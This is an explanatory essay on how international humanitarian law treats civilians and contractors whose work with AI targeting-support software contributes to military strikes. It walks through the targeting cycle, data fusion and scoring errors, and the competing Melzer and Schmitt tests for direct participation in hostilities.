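# Where AI decision support becomes participation in lethal targeting

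## Support and participation: the legal questions behind the distinction

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from predicting engine failures to proposing which buildings to bomb. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva, puts logistics, training and maintenance at one end of this range and autonomous weapons at the other. Software that sorts intelligence, identifies possible targets and recommends ways to strike them falls in between, and the briefing describes such uses in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. This software is usually called decision support, which implies that it only informs the person who decides, and that only the person's decision is part of the attack. Commanders, companies and lawyers rely on this distinction for different purposes, and different legal rules apply to each.

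### The law in outline

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of armed conflict or the law of war, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. It binds aggressor and defender equally, and a separate body of law covers whether a state had the right to go to war. The main IHL treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains most of the detailed rules on targeting in wars between states. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, the United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. For these three states, the argument therefore rests largely on custom, which is practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it. Custom binds them without a treaty. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian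 Law notes that the customary rules on who is a civilian and when civilians lose protection apply both in wars between states and in wars that involve armed groups.

The central rule is the principle of distinction, which requires parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Combatants are, roughly, the members of a party's armed forces. They have a right to fight, so an enemy who captures them cannot try them merely for having fought, but their status also exposes them to attack. Nearly everyone else is a civilian, and the law protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

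No treaty defines "direct participation in hostilities". The best-known attempt to define it is a document from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), written after five meetings with legal experts. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) sets out three tests, which concern the harm an act is likely to cause, how directly it causes that harm, and how it relates to the conflict. The ICRC presents the guidance as its own, non-binding view of existing law.

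"Attack" is also a technical term for any act of violence against the adversary, in defence as well as in offence, so an air-defence crew that shoots down a bomber carries out an attack. Hostilities include more than attacks. A person can commit a hostile act without using a weapon, which is why the status of people who work at screens is open to argument.

Protection from attack means only that the enemy may not aim at civilians. An attack on a military objective can still lawfully kill civilians nearby, provided that the attacker does not expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. However, the enemy may aim at civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, and Melzer points out that an attacker who strikes something nearby need not count harm to these civilians when weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

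### Decision support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision support system is a computer tool that gives people information to help them decide. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, list three functions: describing a situation, for instance by filtering and flagging reports; forecasting, for instance where enemy troops will move; and recommending an action, which includes nominating a target. Some systems do all three and some only one. Such systems are old, but current ones use machine learning and large language models to combine far more data than a human staff could read. In each case a person receives the output and, at least formally, makes the decision.

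An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An operator may watch it and be able to stop it, but it does not need the operator's input to fire. It does not need AI either, since some classifications include landmines. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that states have not agreed on a common definition for use in international forums. The United States defines the term in a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, based mainly on the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets and much less on the machine's sophistication.

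The practical difference is that an autonomous weapon that misidentifies a bus as a troop carrier attacks the bus, while the same error by a decision support system leads to an attack only if someone believes it and acts on it.

That difference is real, but the same machine can fall on either side of it. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode a human operator orders the engagement, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages the selected target itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that some weapons could operate fully autonomously, but militaries field them as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy require it. It therefore makes more sense to classify a particular use of a system than the system itself. A support tool whose users approve everything it proposes may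 differ little from an autonomous weapon, though how much legal weight human approval carries is a separate question.

A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. In *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive's new definition of autonomy should cover the software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Their main evidence is Delta, the Ukrainian software that merges sensor data and coordinates drones. Drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and Bondar and Mande conclude that the software connecting them has become the fighting system rather than a supporting one.

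This is persuasive as a judgement about military importance, although the paper places fully autonomous decisions across the whole chain in the future. The new label would have more limited legal consequences. States that have joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons for lawfulness. Blanchard and Bruun find that this duty clearly covers autonomous weapons but that its reach over decision support remains unsettled, so calling the software a weapon could bring it under review. The label would not settle the legal position of the people who write the software, since Melzer lists weapons production among the ordinary civilian contributions to a war effort.

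### Why software cannot take part in hostilities

In law, only people can participate in hostilities, so commentators who ask whether an AI system has itself become a participant in a war are asking a question with no legal answer. Melzer defines "hostilities" as the parties' collective resort to means and methods of injuring the enemy, and "participation" as an individual person's involvement in them. A targeting program is one of those means. It has no civilian immunity to lose, and the servers it runs on are objects, which come under a different rule. The question can be answered only for a person, such as the engineer who adjusted the program or the analyst who passed on its output.

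The next step is to examine what that person did. On Melzer's reading, direct participation consists of specific acts, whatever the person's status, function or affiliation. An employee of a defence company therefore does not participate merely by working there, but can do so through a specific act, even with a civilian job title. The same employee might take a direct part in hostilities for an hour and have full protection again the next day.

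Humans, not machines, also remain legally responsible for decisions to use force, according to ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI. The Pentagon agrees, at least in principle. Its statement, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, places responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool on the human operator and the chain of command. But assigning responsibility for a strike does not settle whom the enemy may lawfully attack in return.

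### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether an AI system supports a strike or forms part of it may want to know any of the following:

- May the enemy attack this civilian?
- May the enemy attack this object?
- Has this state joined the war, or helped another state to break the law?
- Who must verify the target before the attack?

A civilian who participates directly in hostilities loses protection from attack for as long as the act lasts. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the person is protected. IHL does not forbid civilians to participate, but it gives them no privilege to do so. They therefore lack combatant immunity, and domestic courts may try them for acts that a soldier could lawfully commit.

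An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This test does not depend on whether anyone participates in hostilities. The ICRC applies this scheme to technology companies. Their staff and property are civilian by default, but staff can lose protection through certain activities and property through certain uses, and either can happen without the other. For example, if an army runs its targeting software in a commercial data centre, the building may be a military objective even if the night technician takes no direct part in hostilities. In that case, an attacker must still weigh the technician's expected death as civilian harm.

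Different rules apply to states. One set determines whether a state has become a party to the conflict, and another whether it is responsible for assisting someone else's wrongful act. A state that supplies satellite images for a lawful strike has not assisted a violation of IHL, but its involvement may bring it closer to being a party to the war. If it knowingly supplies images for a strike on a working hospital, it may share responsibility for a violation whether or not it has become a party. Melzer explicitly excludes the law on force between states from his analysis, so a finding that a company's analyst took a direct part in hostilities does not show that the analyst's home state went to war.

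Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must take precautions to limit harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch argues that this presupposes a decision-maker with the training, information and time to exercise judgement. An official who answers criticism of AI targeting by pointing out that a human makes the final decision may help to show that the attacker met these duties. But the human's role has no bearing on whether the building that housed the software was a military objective, and it cannot by itself restore protection to a contractor who took part before the final decision.

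### Soldiers and contractors

The line between support and participation hardly affects whether the enemy may lawfully attack a soldier. Melzer is categorical that members of regular state armed forces are not civilians, whatever their conduct or function. A sergeant who schedules fuel deliveries is as lawful a target as a fighter pilot. The law protects medical and religious personnel and anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, but it makes no exception for soldiers who do office work. If uniformed personnel did all of an army's AI work, the question of direct participation would hardly arise.

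Armed forces have handed many traditionally military jobs to private contractors and civilian employees, who remain civilians even when they travel with the troops. The line between support and direct participation in hostilities determines whether an enemy may deliberately kill them. Melzer thought in 2009 that the great majority of contractors did work that clearly involved no direct participation, but he was describing the contractors of that time, before the current generation of targeting software.

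A state can make contractors members of its armed forces, either formally or by giving them a continuous combat function, a lasting role that consists of taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the broader view that prevailed among the experts the ICRC consulted, contractors whom a state authorises to take a direct part in hostilities on its behalf cease to be civilians, even without formal incorporation. But establishing whether a state has authorised direct participation still requires determining whether the work it assigned amounts to that.

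### Five workers and one missile

In a hypothetical case, two states are at war, and an aircraft from one fires a missile at an enemy air-defence launcher hidden under trees. The officer who approved the strike and the pilot who released the missile are combatants. Five civilians who work for private companies also contributed to the strike. They carry no weapons and have not joined the armed forces.

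1. The home engineer improves a general image-recognition model from her house, months before the strike. Farms and hospitals use the same model.
2. The labeller marks vehicles in images from the war zone, so that a military version of the model, the detector, can learn to tell a launcher from a lorry.
3. The headquarters engineer works beside the military staff and tunes the detector for this campaign, adjusting it to the terrain and to the enemy's camouflage.
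4. The contract analyst sees the detector's alert, confirms that the image shows a launcher, and sends its coordinates to the strike cell, the team that organises the attack.
5. The logistics contractor runs software that keeps track of munitions and aircraft. For this strike, the software assigns the missile and the aircraft that will carry it.

Two things indicate each person's legal position better than physical distance from the launcher: how closely their work relates to this particular launcher, and how many decisions by other people come between that work and the explosion. The analyst may be on another continent. The headquarters engineer works inside a building that the enemy may well be entitled to bomb, and she could die there as incidental harm without ever having taken a direct part in hostilities.

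The same strike raises the other questions. The detector's servers may be in a company's data centre. The labeller may live in a country that considers itself outside the war but whose government supplied some of the images. Before approving the strike, the officer had to verify that the shape under the trees was a launcher, relying on little more than the detector's alert and the analyst's confirmation.

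## The targeting cycle and what AI does at each stage

The officer who approves the strike on the launcher is carrying out one step in what armed forces call the targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual for operations that combine several branches of the armed forces, divides the American version into six phases. American officers still study these phases under the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026). NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) also has six phases, with much the same content. Both manuals describe how staffs should work, so they are not evidence of how any staff prepared a particular strike.

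A commander sets objectives, and staff develop targets to meet them. Specialists match weapons to the targets and estimate the effects. The commander then approves a list of targets and assigns forces to them. Units carry out the attacks, and analysts assess the results to inform the next round. These phases overlap.

The word "target" implies less here than in ordinary speech. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use it for anything that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for attack or other action. NATO adds that calling something a target does not make an attack on it lawful. Staff may keep a target on file for years without striking it.

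Blanchard and Bruun find possible uses for AI decision support throughout the cycle, whereas autonomous weapons operate only during execution. They distinguish three functions (describing, predicting and recommending), which often occur together in a single stage.

| Stage | What goes in | What AI can do | What comes out, and for whom | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Political direction, intelligence on the enemy | Predict how a plan might unfold, through wargames | Targeting guidance, for the whole staff | The commander sets priorities and limits |
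| Target development | Images, intercepts, existing databases | Describe changes at a site; predict its purpose; recommend it as a target | Target folders, for the officers who validate targets | Analysts decide what to put forward |
| Validation and listing | Target folders, the no-strike list | Describe gaps and conflicts in the data; recommend an order of priority | Ranked lists, for the commander | Officers accept, restrict or reject each target |
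| Weapon-target pairing | The target's size and hardness, weapon data, information on nearby civilians | Predict damage and civilian harm; recommend a weapon | Options with estimates, for planners and the commander | Planners choose which options to present |
| Approval | Draft list, estimates, state of available forces | Describe the options in summary; recommend one | Approved list and orders, for the units | The commander approves, changes or rejects the list |
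| Execution | Orders, live sensor data | Describe the target's position; predict its movement; recommend an attacking unit | Confirmed location and order to engage, for the crew | An authorised officer decides whether to go ahead |
| Assessment | Images taken after the strike, mission reports | Describe the damage; recommend another strike | Damage report, for the commander and target analysts | The commander decides whether to strike again |

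Blanchard and Bruun regard AI support for setting objectives as more of an aspiration than a reality, although wargaming software may influence objectives indirectly. They place current and near-future uses of AI mainly in the later stages of the cycle.

### Deliberate targeting: from objectives to an approved list

In deliberate targeting, a force plans attacks on targets it already knows exist. It schedules some of these attacks for a fixed time and holds others "on call" until a commander wants them. The commander's initial guidance affects the software even if no AI helped write that guidance. If the guidance gives mobile air-defence launchers top priority, for example, a program that sorts alerts by priority will show analysts the launcher alerts first.

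Analysts then break the enemy's capabilities into parts. An air-defence network includes missile sites, radars and airfields, and each airfield has runways, fuel and munitions. For each part, analysts ask how much the network depends on it, how easily an attack could disable it and how quickly the enemy could repair it.

An object enters the process when someone nominates it for development. Staff open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that holds intelligence, planning and legal information about the object. Once the folder meets the required standard, the object joins a list of candidates. Officers validate candidates by checking them against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. They place validated targets on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if conditions apply to an attack. The commanders of the air, land and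 naval forces nominate targets from these lists for attack in a particular period, and the overall commander approves a single ranked list.

"Nomination" can therefore mean proposing to study an object or to attack it. Readers of a report that an AI system "nominates targets" cannot tell which kind of proposal the system makes, or how much checking remains.

One optional check is vetting, in which American commanders ask the intelligence agencies to examine whether the folder describes the target's function correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend it for targets that carry a high risk of mistaken identity or that may have both civilian and military uses. They advise against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies. The agencies' answers do not restrict the commander's authority to attack. NATO leaves vetting to its member states, but its own intelligence staff check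 the accuracy of the supporting intelligence, and validation covers the credibility of the sources. If AI multiplies the number of candidate targets but the number of reviewers stays the same, each candidate will receive less of this scrutiny.

Specialists next work out how to attack each target. They identify its weak points, match weapons to them, discard options that are impractical or that the force has no authority to use, and estimate the effects of the rest. Their models use the target's size, shape and hardness, the damage the commander wants, and details such as the weapon's release altitude and angle of fall. They predict the effect of a given weapon on that target, or the number of weapons needed. Planners later compare these options with the munitions and aircraft available.

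Military planners used such models before the current generation of AI. The newer systems include language models. Blanchard and Bruun cite an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing which munition to use against a target. They also report suggestions that AI could improve estimates of civilian harm, for instance by mapping critical infrastructure.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that small changes in circumstances can make these estimates wrong, and they do not allow casualty figures alone to settle whether a strike goes ahead. Dorsey (2025) notes in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that the models often leave out secondary explosions and longer-term effects. She also describes the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which American forces once needed higher-level approval for a strike. It was never meant as a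 legal limit, but Dorsey argues that it could still influence what commanders regarded as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped it from doctrine by 2018.

Finally, the commander approves, changes or rejects the draft list. In NATO, the approved list is a formal order to engage the targets on it. Approval does not guarantee an attack, because there may be more targets than available aircraft can reach, and priorities may change before the mission begins.

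### Dynamic targeting: when a target appears during operations

Suppose that nobody had planned to attack the launcher under the trees that day. Forces handle such targets through dynamic targeting, usually within the current 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six steps, which in this case might go as follows:

1. **Find.** The detector flags a shape in a surveillance image. Staff may pursue it, leave it to the planners of deliberate attacks, keep examining it, discard it or add it to the no-strike list.
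2. **Fix.** Staff point more sensors at the spot. The contract analyst confirms that the shape is a launcher and sends its coordinates to the strike cell. Staff also estimate how long it is likely to stay there.
3. **Track.** Sensors follow the launcher, and software updates its position.
4. **Target.** Officers check that an attack would be lawful and within the commander's guidance, estimate civilian harm and compare ways of attacking. The logistics contractor's software assigns a missile and an aircraft, and the officer approves the strike.
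5. **Engage.** The strike cell transmits the order and the pilot releases the missile.
6. **Assess.** Analysts check whether the missile hit and make a first estimate of the damage.

The decision to attack falls in the step called "target", before "engage". This step compresses validation, weapon choice and approval, which in deliberate targeting may involve several groups over a longer period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require the same general standard of care but accept that staff may know less about the target when they attack. If one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, it may complete all six steps, with a much shorter approval process.

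A single strike can also combine deliberate and dynamic targeting. For an on-call target, staff prepare the attack in advance but may have to locate the target on the day. Blanchard and Bruun mention the Israeli system "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a person already designated as a target reaches a given location. Its alert can determine when and where an attack takes place, even though the system does not choose the person.

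Finding, fixing, tracking and assessing require large amounts of intelligence, so they are natural uses for AI. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* defines AI decision support broadly, as software that uses AI tools to take in, generate, share and act on information. It cites media reports that one such product, the Maven Smart System, was central to the sustained pace of targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

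### How fusion turns detections into one tracked object

A drone's camera may record a vehicle, and a radar may pick up movement nearby a minute later. Intelligence fusion has to establish whether both sensors detected the same vehicle. A common method first puts all detections on the same map and clock. The software then uses the vehicle's last known position and speed to predict where it should be now, and checks whether the new detection is close enough to match.

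"Close enough" depends on how precise the data are. Suppose the prediction has a typical error, or standard deviation, of 100 metres, and a radar with a typical error of 50 metres detects a vehicle 80 metres further along the road. If the errors are independent, the typical gap between the prediction and a detection of the same vehicle is √(100² + 50²), or about 112 metres. The 80-metre gap is smaller than that, so the software adds the detection to the existing track.

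It then combines the two positions, giving more weight to the more precise one. The radar's weight is 100² / (100² + 50²), or 0.8, which places the vehicle 64 metres beyond the predicted point. The typical error falls to about 45 metres, lower than that of either the prediction or the radar reading.

However, this precision is false if there were two vehicles. If a lorry was driving 80 metres ahead of the launcher, the software may merge them into one track and label the lorry "launcher". Continuous tracking therefore matters. If staff lose a track, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect them to repeat the fix and perhaps the find.

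Software can combine evidence about identity in a similar way. Suppose one in ten vehicles of this size in the area is a launcher, so the odds that any one of them is a launcher are 1 to 9. The detector flags one of these vehicles. It raises an alert eight times as often for launchers as for other vehicles, so the odds rise to 8 to 9, a probability of 47 percent. Someone then intercepts a radio signal from the vehicle that is five times as likely to come from a launcher as from another vehicle, which raises the odds to 40 to 9, or about 82 percent. If the software forwards every vehicle above 80 percent, this one becomes a candidate target.

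The multiplication is valid only if the alert and the intercept are independent. If the person who classified the signal did so because of the detector's alert, the intercept adds nothing and the probability is still 47 percent. With lower starting odds, such as one launcher in a hundred vehicles, the same two pieces of evidence give a probability of only 29 percent.

### How a score turns a person into a candidate

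To identify people, software must also connect data to a name. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war, and the AI Now Institute illustrated this in July 2026 with a fictional case, *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. The institute's announcement, *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain with Airwars* (2026), describes militaries as "offloading life and death decisions to flawed technologies". The case therefore argues as well as explains, and it cannot show how often such failures happen.

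In the story, an army has placed a digital boundary around a disused community centre where its software detected unmarked trucks. A phone crosses the boundary and sends a text. A program translates the text, and the translation includes the words "launching soon". Registration records link the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another program scores residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army and classifies anyone who scores 7 or more as a member.

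Christo's score is seven. The evidence includes six calls to members of the opposing army in two weeks, three trips near one of its bases, and social media contacts. About 30 percent of the Facebook contacts are members of that army. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the classification. Commanders send a drone, and its software identifies large boxes and "military-aged males" at the site. The analyst recommends a strike before the trucks leave.

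Each step adds an inference. Registration records indicate who registered a phone, but someone else may be carrying it. A soldier's brother could just as easily have the same pattern of calls and contacts. The score summarises how closely Christo's data resemble those of known members, while the legal question is whether he is a member or is taking a direct part in hostilities.

The threshold is also a human choice. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) explains that people must convert qualitative legal judgements into numerical parameters to use AI for targeting. If the army in the story lowered its threshold to six, more residents would become candidates without any new evidence about them. The person who sets the threshold may never see Christo's file, but their choice helps determine whether an analyst opens it.

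Even an apparently accurate system can flag many civilians if the people it searches for are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a town's 100,000 residents belong to an armed force, and that the system flags 90 percent of them and only 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 900 members and 990 other people, so more than half of the people it flags will not be members. Reviewers could correct these errors, but only if they have enough time and some evidence that the system has not already used.

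### How an outdated label passes through the cycle

An error can also enter the targeting cycle before any AI is involved. Suppose a military database lists a building as a barracks, but the soldiers left two years ago and a clinic has moved in.

The "barracks" label goes into the target folder, and analysts count the building as part of the enemy's ground forces. Change-detection software flags frequent traffic, which an analyst who has read the label interprets as troop movements. A search of the no-strike list finds nothing because nobody has added the clinic to it. At validation, a barracks fits the commander's guidance and looks like a lawful target. If the commander sees no particular risk of mistaken identity, the intelligence agencies never vet the target.

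The label then leads planners to assume that the people inside are soldiers, so their estimate of civilian harm is low and a larger weapon seems acceptable. The commander who approves the strike receives a validated target, a suitable weapon and a low estimate of harm. All three depend on the same old database entry, so they are not separate reasons for confidence.

Execution offers another chance to notice the mistake. NATO requires positive identification to cover an object's function as well as its location. A camera can confirm that the intended building is at the given coordinates, but it may be hard to see from the air whether the building houses soldiers or patients. After the strike, analysts may correctly report that the weapon destroyed the building. If developers later train a model on that record, the training data will include the mislabeled building as a correctly identified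 barracks.

Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine includes safeguards such as continuously updating the no-strike list and re-examining planned targets during execution. AI could also help, for example by checking an old label against recent images and flagging a new ambulance bay. These checks work only if they use information from sources other than the original label, and dynamic targeting leaves less time to look for it.

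### Three possible lines between support and strike

Anyone who distinguishes support from participation by stage has to say where in this cycle the strike begins. It could begin when someone singles out a target, when an officer approves the attack, or when a weapon applies force.

The argument for drawing the line early is that singling out a target directs a general capability at one person or object. The home engineer's model can recognise launchers in general, while the analyst confirms a particular launcher. Blanchard and Bruun observe that although force is applied during execution, the decision to use it can originate in any earlier phase. They add that a system that ranks targets influences which ones its users see and focus on. Even an officer who is free to reject bad proposals can consider only the targets that someone has put forward.

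But singling out is often gradual, and much of it never leads to an attack. The system in the Airwars story scores residents in general, so it is unclear whether Christo is singled out when the system calculates his score, when the score reaches seven or when the analyst confirms it. Staff who investigate an object may discover that it is a school and put it on the no-strike list. Drawing the line this early would count much ordinary intelligence work as part of attacks that never happen, including work that prevents them.

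Drawing the line at approval would tie it to an identifiable officer with authority to decide, but the cycle contains several approvals: officers validate a target, a commander approves the ranked list, and someone may still have to authorise the engagement on the day. Approval can also come before or after the analyst's work. In the strike on the launcher, the analyst identifies and locates the target before the officer approves the attack. For an on-call target, an analyst may do nearly identical work after a commander has approved the plan. A line at approval would therefore count one analyst's work as support and the other's as part of the strike, even though both supplied the coordinates for an attack.

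The application of force is the easiest of the three to observe, and it is where autonomous weapons differ most clearly from decision support. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) notes that much of the existing debate has focused on such weapons, with comparatively little attention to decision support. But if participation began only when force was applied, the officer who ordered the strike would count as merely supporting it. That would also fit poorly with the planners' own duty to take precautions.

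Intelligence work continues after the weapon is released. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's version of the cycle, the track step continues until staff know whether the attack achieved its intended effect. If the launcher moves while the missile is in flight, and the missile can receive corrections, the person who updates the launcher's position helps determine where the missile lands. That person may be the same civilian analyst who confirmed the first image, using the same software.

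## Direct participation in hostilities: the three tests and their rivals

Whether the enemy may lawfully attack the analyst who updates the launcher's position depends on Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, the treaty source of the rule on direct participation. The article does not define "direct part" or explain when participation begins and ends.

The word "direct" implies that civilians can also participate indirectly without losing their protection. Melzer builds on this distinction and on a 1987 commentary in which the ICRC considered a definition limited to combat too narrow and one covering the whole war effort too broad, because in modern warfare the entire population contributes in some way.

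Most states have filled the gap with examples. *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Schmitt, 2010) quotes several military manuals that do this. Under the British manual, civilians who man an anti-aircraft gun take a direct part, while those who work in munitions factories or drive military transport vehicles do not. The US Navy's handbook tells its forces to make an "honest determination" from a person's behaviour, location, clothing and other available information. Schmitt, a law professor who took part in the ICRC's expert meetings, recalls that the experts also began with examples. They soon agreed that a civilian who attacks soldiers takes a direct part and that a canteen worker does not, but they disagreed about a civilian who drives an ammunition truck in a combat zone. Such disagreements showed that they needed criteria.

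Under Melzer's criteria, an act counts as direct participation only if it passes all three tests: threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus.

### Threshold of harm

The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people, or destroy objects, that the law protects from attack. It need not succeed, so a civilian who shoots at a soldier and misses still meets this test.

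Military harm need not involve violence, and the amount of harm does not matter. Melzer's examples include clearing the enemy's mines, breaking into its military computer networks, tapping its high command's communications, and guarding captured soldiers so that their comrades cannot free them. If an act has no adverse military effect, only death, injury or destruction meets the threshold. Cutting off a town's water may be unlawful without meeting it. Refusing to help an army, for example by declining to act as its lookout, does not meet the threshold either.

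This test excludes little of the work behind a modern strike. Melzer accepts that even feeding soldiers or making their ammunition may eventually lead to the required kind of harm. Most disputes are therefore about how directly an act causes the harm.

### Direct causation and the "integral part" rule

Melzer calls causation direct when the act brings about the harm "in one causal step". Planting or detonating a roadside bomb meets this test, but buying the components, or assembling the bomb and storing it in a workshop, does not, even if an unbroken chain of events leads from the workshop to the explosion. Those acts build up a party's capacity to cause harm, which someone else must then use. Melzer also includes in this category finance, fuel and electricity supply, general recruitment and training, scientific research, and the design and production of weapons.

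On its own, the one-step rule would exclude most of the people who carry out a modern attack. Melzer's example is a drone strike, which may involve remote pilots, people who illuminate the target, aircrews who collect data, specialists who control the missiles, radio operators who transmit orders, and an overall commander. Only a few of them do something that would by itself directly cause harm.

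He therefore adds a second way to meet the test, which is for the act to be an integral part of a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that directly causes the harm. One first asks whether the operation as a whole causes the harm in one step, and then whether this person's act belongs to that operation or merely helps to make such operations possible. Everyone in the drone example, from the data collectors to the commander, meets the test.

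Whether an operation could have succeeded without a person does not determine whether that person took a direct part in hostilities. One of several lookouts at an ambush takes a direct part even if the others would have been enough. An army cannot fight without food, money and ammunition, but the people who provide them do not take a direct part merely because the army depends on them.

Distance and time are only indications of whether an act causes harm directly. Laying a mine that explodes much later and piloting a drone from far away both cause harm directly, while cooking for soldiers in the middle of a battle does not.

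### Trucks, bombs and information

According to Melzer, a civilian who drives ammunition to an active firing position at the front almost certainly takes a direct part in hostilities, because the delivery is integral to combat already under way. If the same driver takes the same cargo from the factory to a port, for shipment to a storehouse in the conflict zone, the trip is too remote from any specific operation to count as direct participation. The truck is a military objective on both trips, but an attacker must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm only on the trip to the port.

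Workers in the factory that made the ammunition remain protected, and Melzer reports that the experts generally agreed on this. The experts also generally regarded weapons scientists as protected, though a few doubted that this could hold in extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons experts during the Second World War, whose knowledge might have decided the outcome. Melzer records this doubt in a footnote and treats research and design as indirect participation, unless someone does the work as an integral part of a specific operation.

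Work counts as direct participation only if it serves a particular operation, but that operation need not yet have a particular target. Civilians at an airfield who load bombs onto an aircraft for an attack take a direct part even if the aircraft leaves the next day and the crew will choose the target only during the mission. They do not take a direct part if they load the same bombs for shipment to another storehouse for unspecified future use. The rule matters for civilians whose software assigns munitions to missions.

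In the example closest to targeting work, a civilian woman repeatedly looked into a building where troops had taken cover and indicated their position to the enemy forces attacking them. She used no weapon, but the experts considered her conduct direct participation if the information was important enough to the direct causation of harm, and so to the execution of a concrete military operation. They compared her role to that of a fire-control system, the equipment that aims a gun.

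Melzer generalises from cases like hers. Identifying and marking targets can be an integral part of an attack, and so can analysing tactical intelligence and transmitting it to attacking forces. Gathering intelligence also counts when done with a view to a specific hostile act. The words "tactical", "attacking" and "specific" set conditions, and a civilian who studies an enemy's long-term arms production does not obviously meet any of them.

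In several of these examples, someone else still decides whether to fire. The soldiers who receive the woman's signal, for example, may ignore it. On Melzer's reading, then, a later decision by another person does not by itself make a contribution mere support.

### Belligerent nexus

The act must also be specifically designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. Bank robbers who exchange fire with police during a war do not take part in it, and neither does a thief who steals army equipment for private use. Civilians who block a road so that insurgents can withdraw meet the test, but refugees who block it while only trying to escape do not, even if they delay an army.

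The design of the act or operation matters here, and the participant's feelings generally do not. Melzer accepts the harsh consequence that civilians forced to fight, and even children, can lose protection. He makes an exception for people who are totally unaware of their role, such as a driver who does not know his vehicle carries a remote-controlled bomb. They keep their protection even though the operation they serve has the required purpose. The exception may also matter to people who prepare data without knowing what it is for.

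Belligerent nexus is the least controversial of the three tests. Schmitt objects mainly to the requirement that the act both support one side and harm another, because an armed group may oppose both sides, as he says Shia militias did in Iraq early in the war. He would require only one or the other. In a review of the debate, *The International Humanitarian Law Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, Bosch (2014) reports Melzer's answer that this would let armed forces use military force against criminals with no connection to the conflict.

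### Schmitt's wider test and Melzer's reply

The ICRC had hoped for a consensus document. According to Bosch, some experts wanted their names removed from the final report, and the ICRC then left out all the outside experts' names and adopted the text as its own. Schmitt became one of the report's most prominent critics. He prefers three tests to a list of examples and accepts all three in outline, but argues that they leave out too many people.

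He mainly criticizes the "one causal step" rule. He points out that it cannot be taken literally, because intelligence from the battlefield may have to pass through fusion, analysis and distribution before it affects the fighting. Yet collecting such intelligence is, in his words, "undeniably direct participation". He would drop the rule and ask only whether the act is an integral part of the hostile conduct of a group or an individual.

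This changes little for intelligence work, since Melzer's "integral part" rule already covers people who supply tactical information for a coordinated attack. It matters more for bomb-makers. Schmitt argues that assembling an improvised bomb near where someone will soon use it is integral to attacks that are almost certain to follow. He adds that a state that discovers the workshop cannot reasonably wait until somebody plants the bomb, because it may never find it again. Nearly all the experts who had military experience, or who served governments then involved in combat, agreed with him. Melzer himself notes that the experts were divided on whether making such bombs could in some circumstances become preparation for a concrete operation.

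Schmitt makes a similar argument about training. Melzer counts an instructor as a direct participant if they prepare someone for a predetermined hostile act. Schmitt would also count one who teaches a recruit to use a suicide vest, even if the instructor does not know when or where the attack will happen, because suicide bombers receive such training only shortly before they attack. But he excludes munitions factory workers because they are far from the battlefield and do not know how, where or when anyone will use the ammunition, so their work is not integral to any particular operation.

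Schmitt's second change would widen the threshold of harm to include acts that strengthen one's own side as well as acts that weaken the enemy. His examples are repairing a damaged runway at a forward airfield and building defences at a base that the enemy is certain to attack. Both disadvantage the enemy, but they strengthen one side more than they damage the other. The change could bring in a great deal of support work, and Schmitt relies on the "integral part" rule to exclude the rest.

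Melzer and Schmitt also disagree about civilians who stand next to a target to deter an air strike. Melzer concludes that they usually keep their protection, because they are a legal obstacle to the strike but can't physically stop it. Schmitt replies that enough volunteers could make any attack unlawful by making the expected civilian harm excessive. They might then hinder the attacker more effectively than people who physically block a bridge, whom soldiers could remove.

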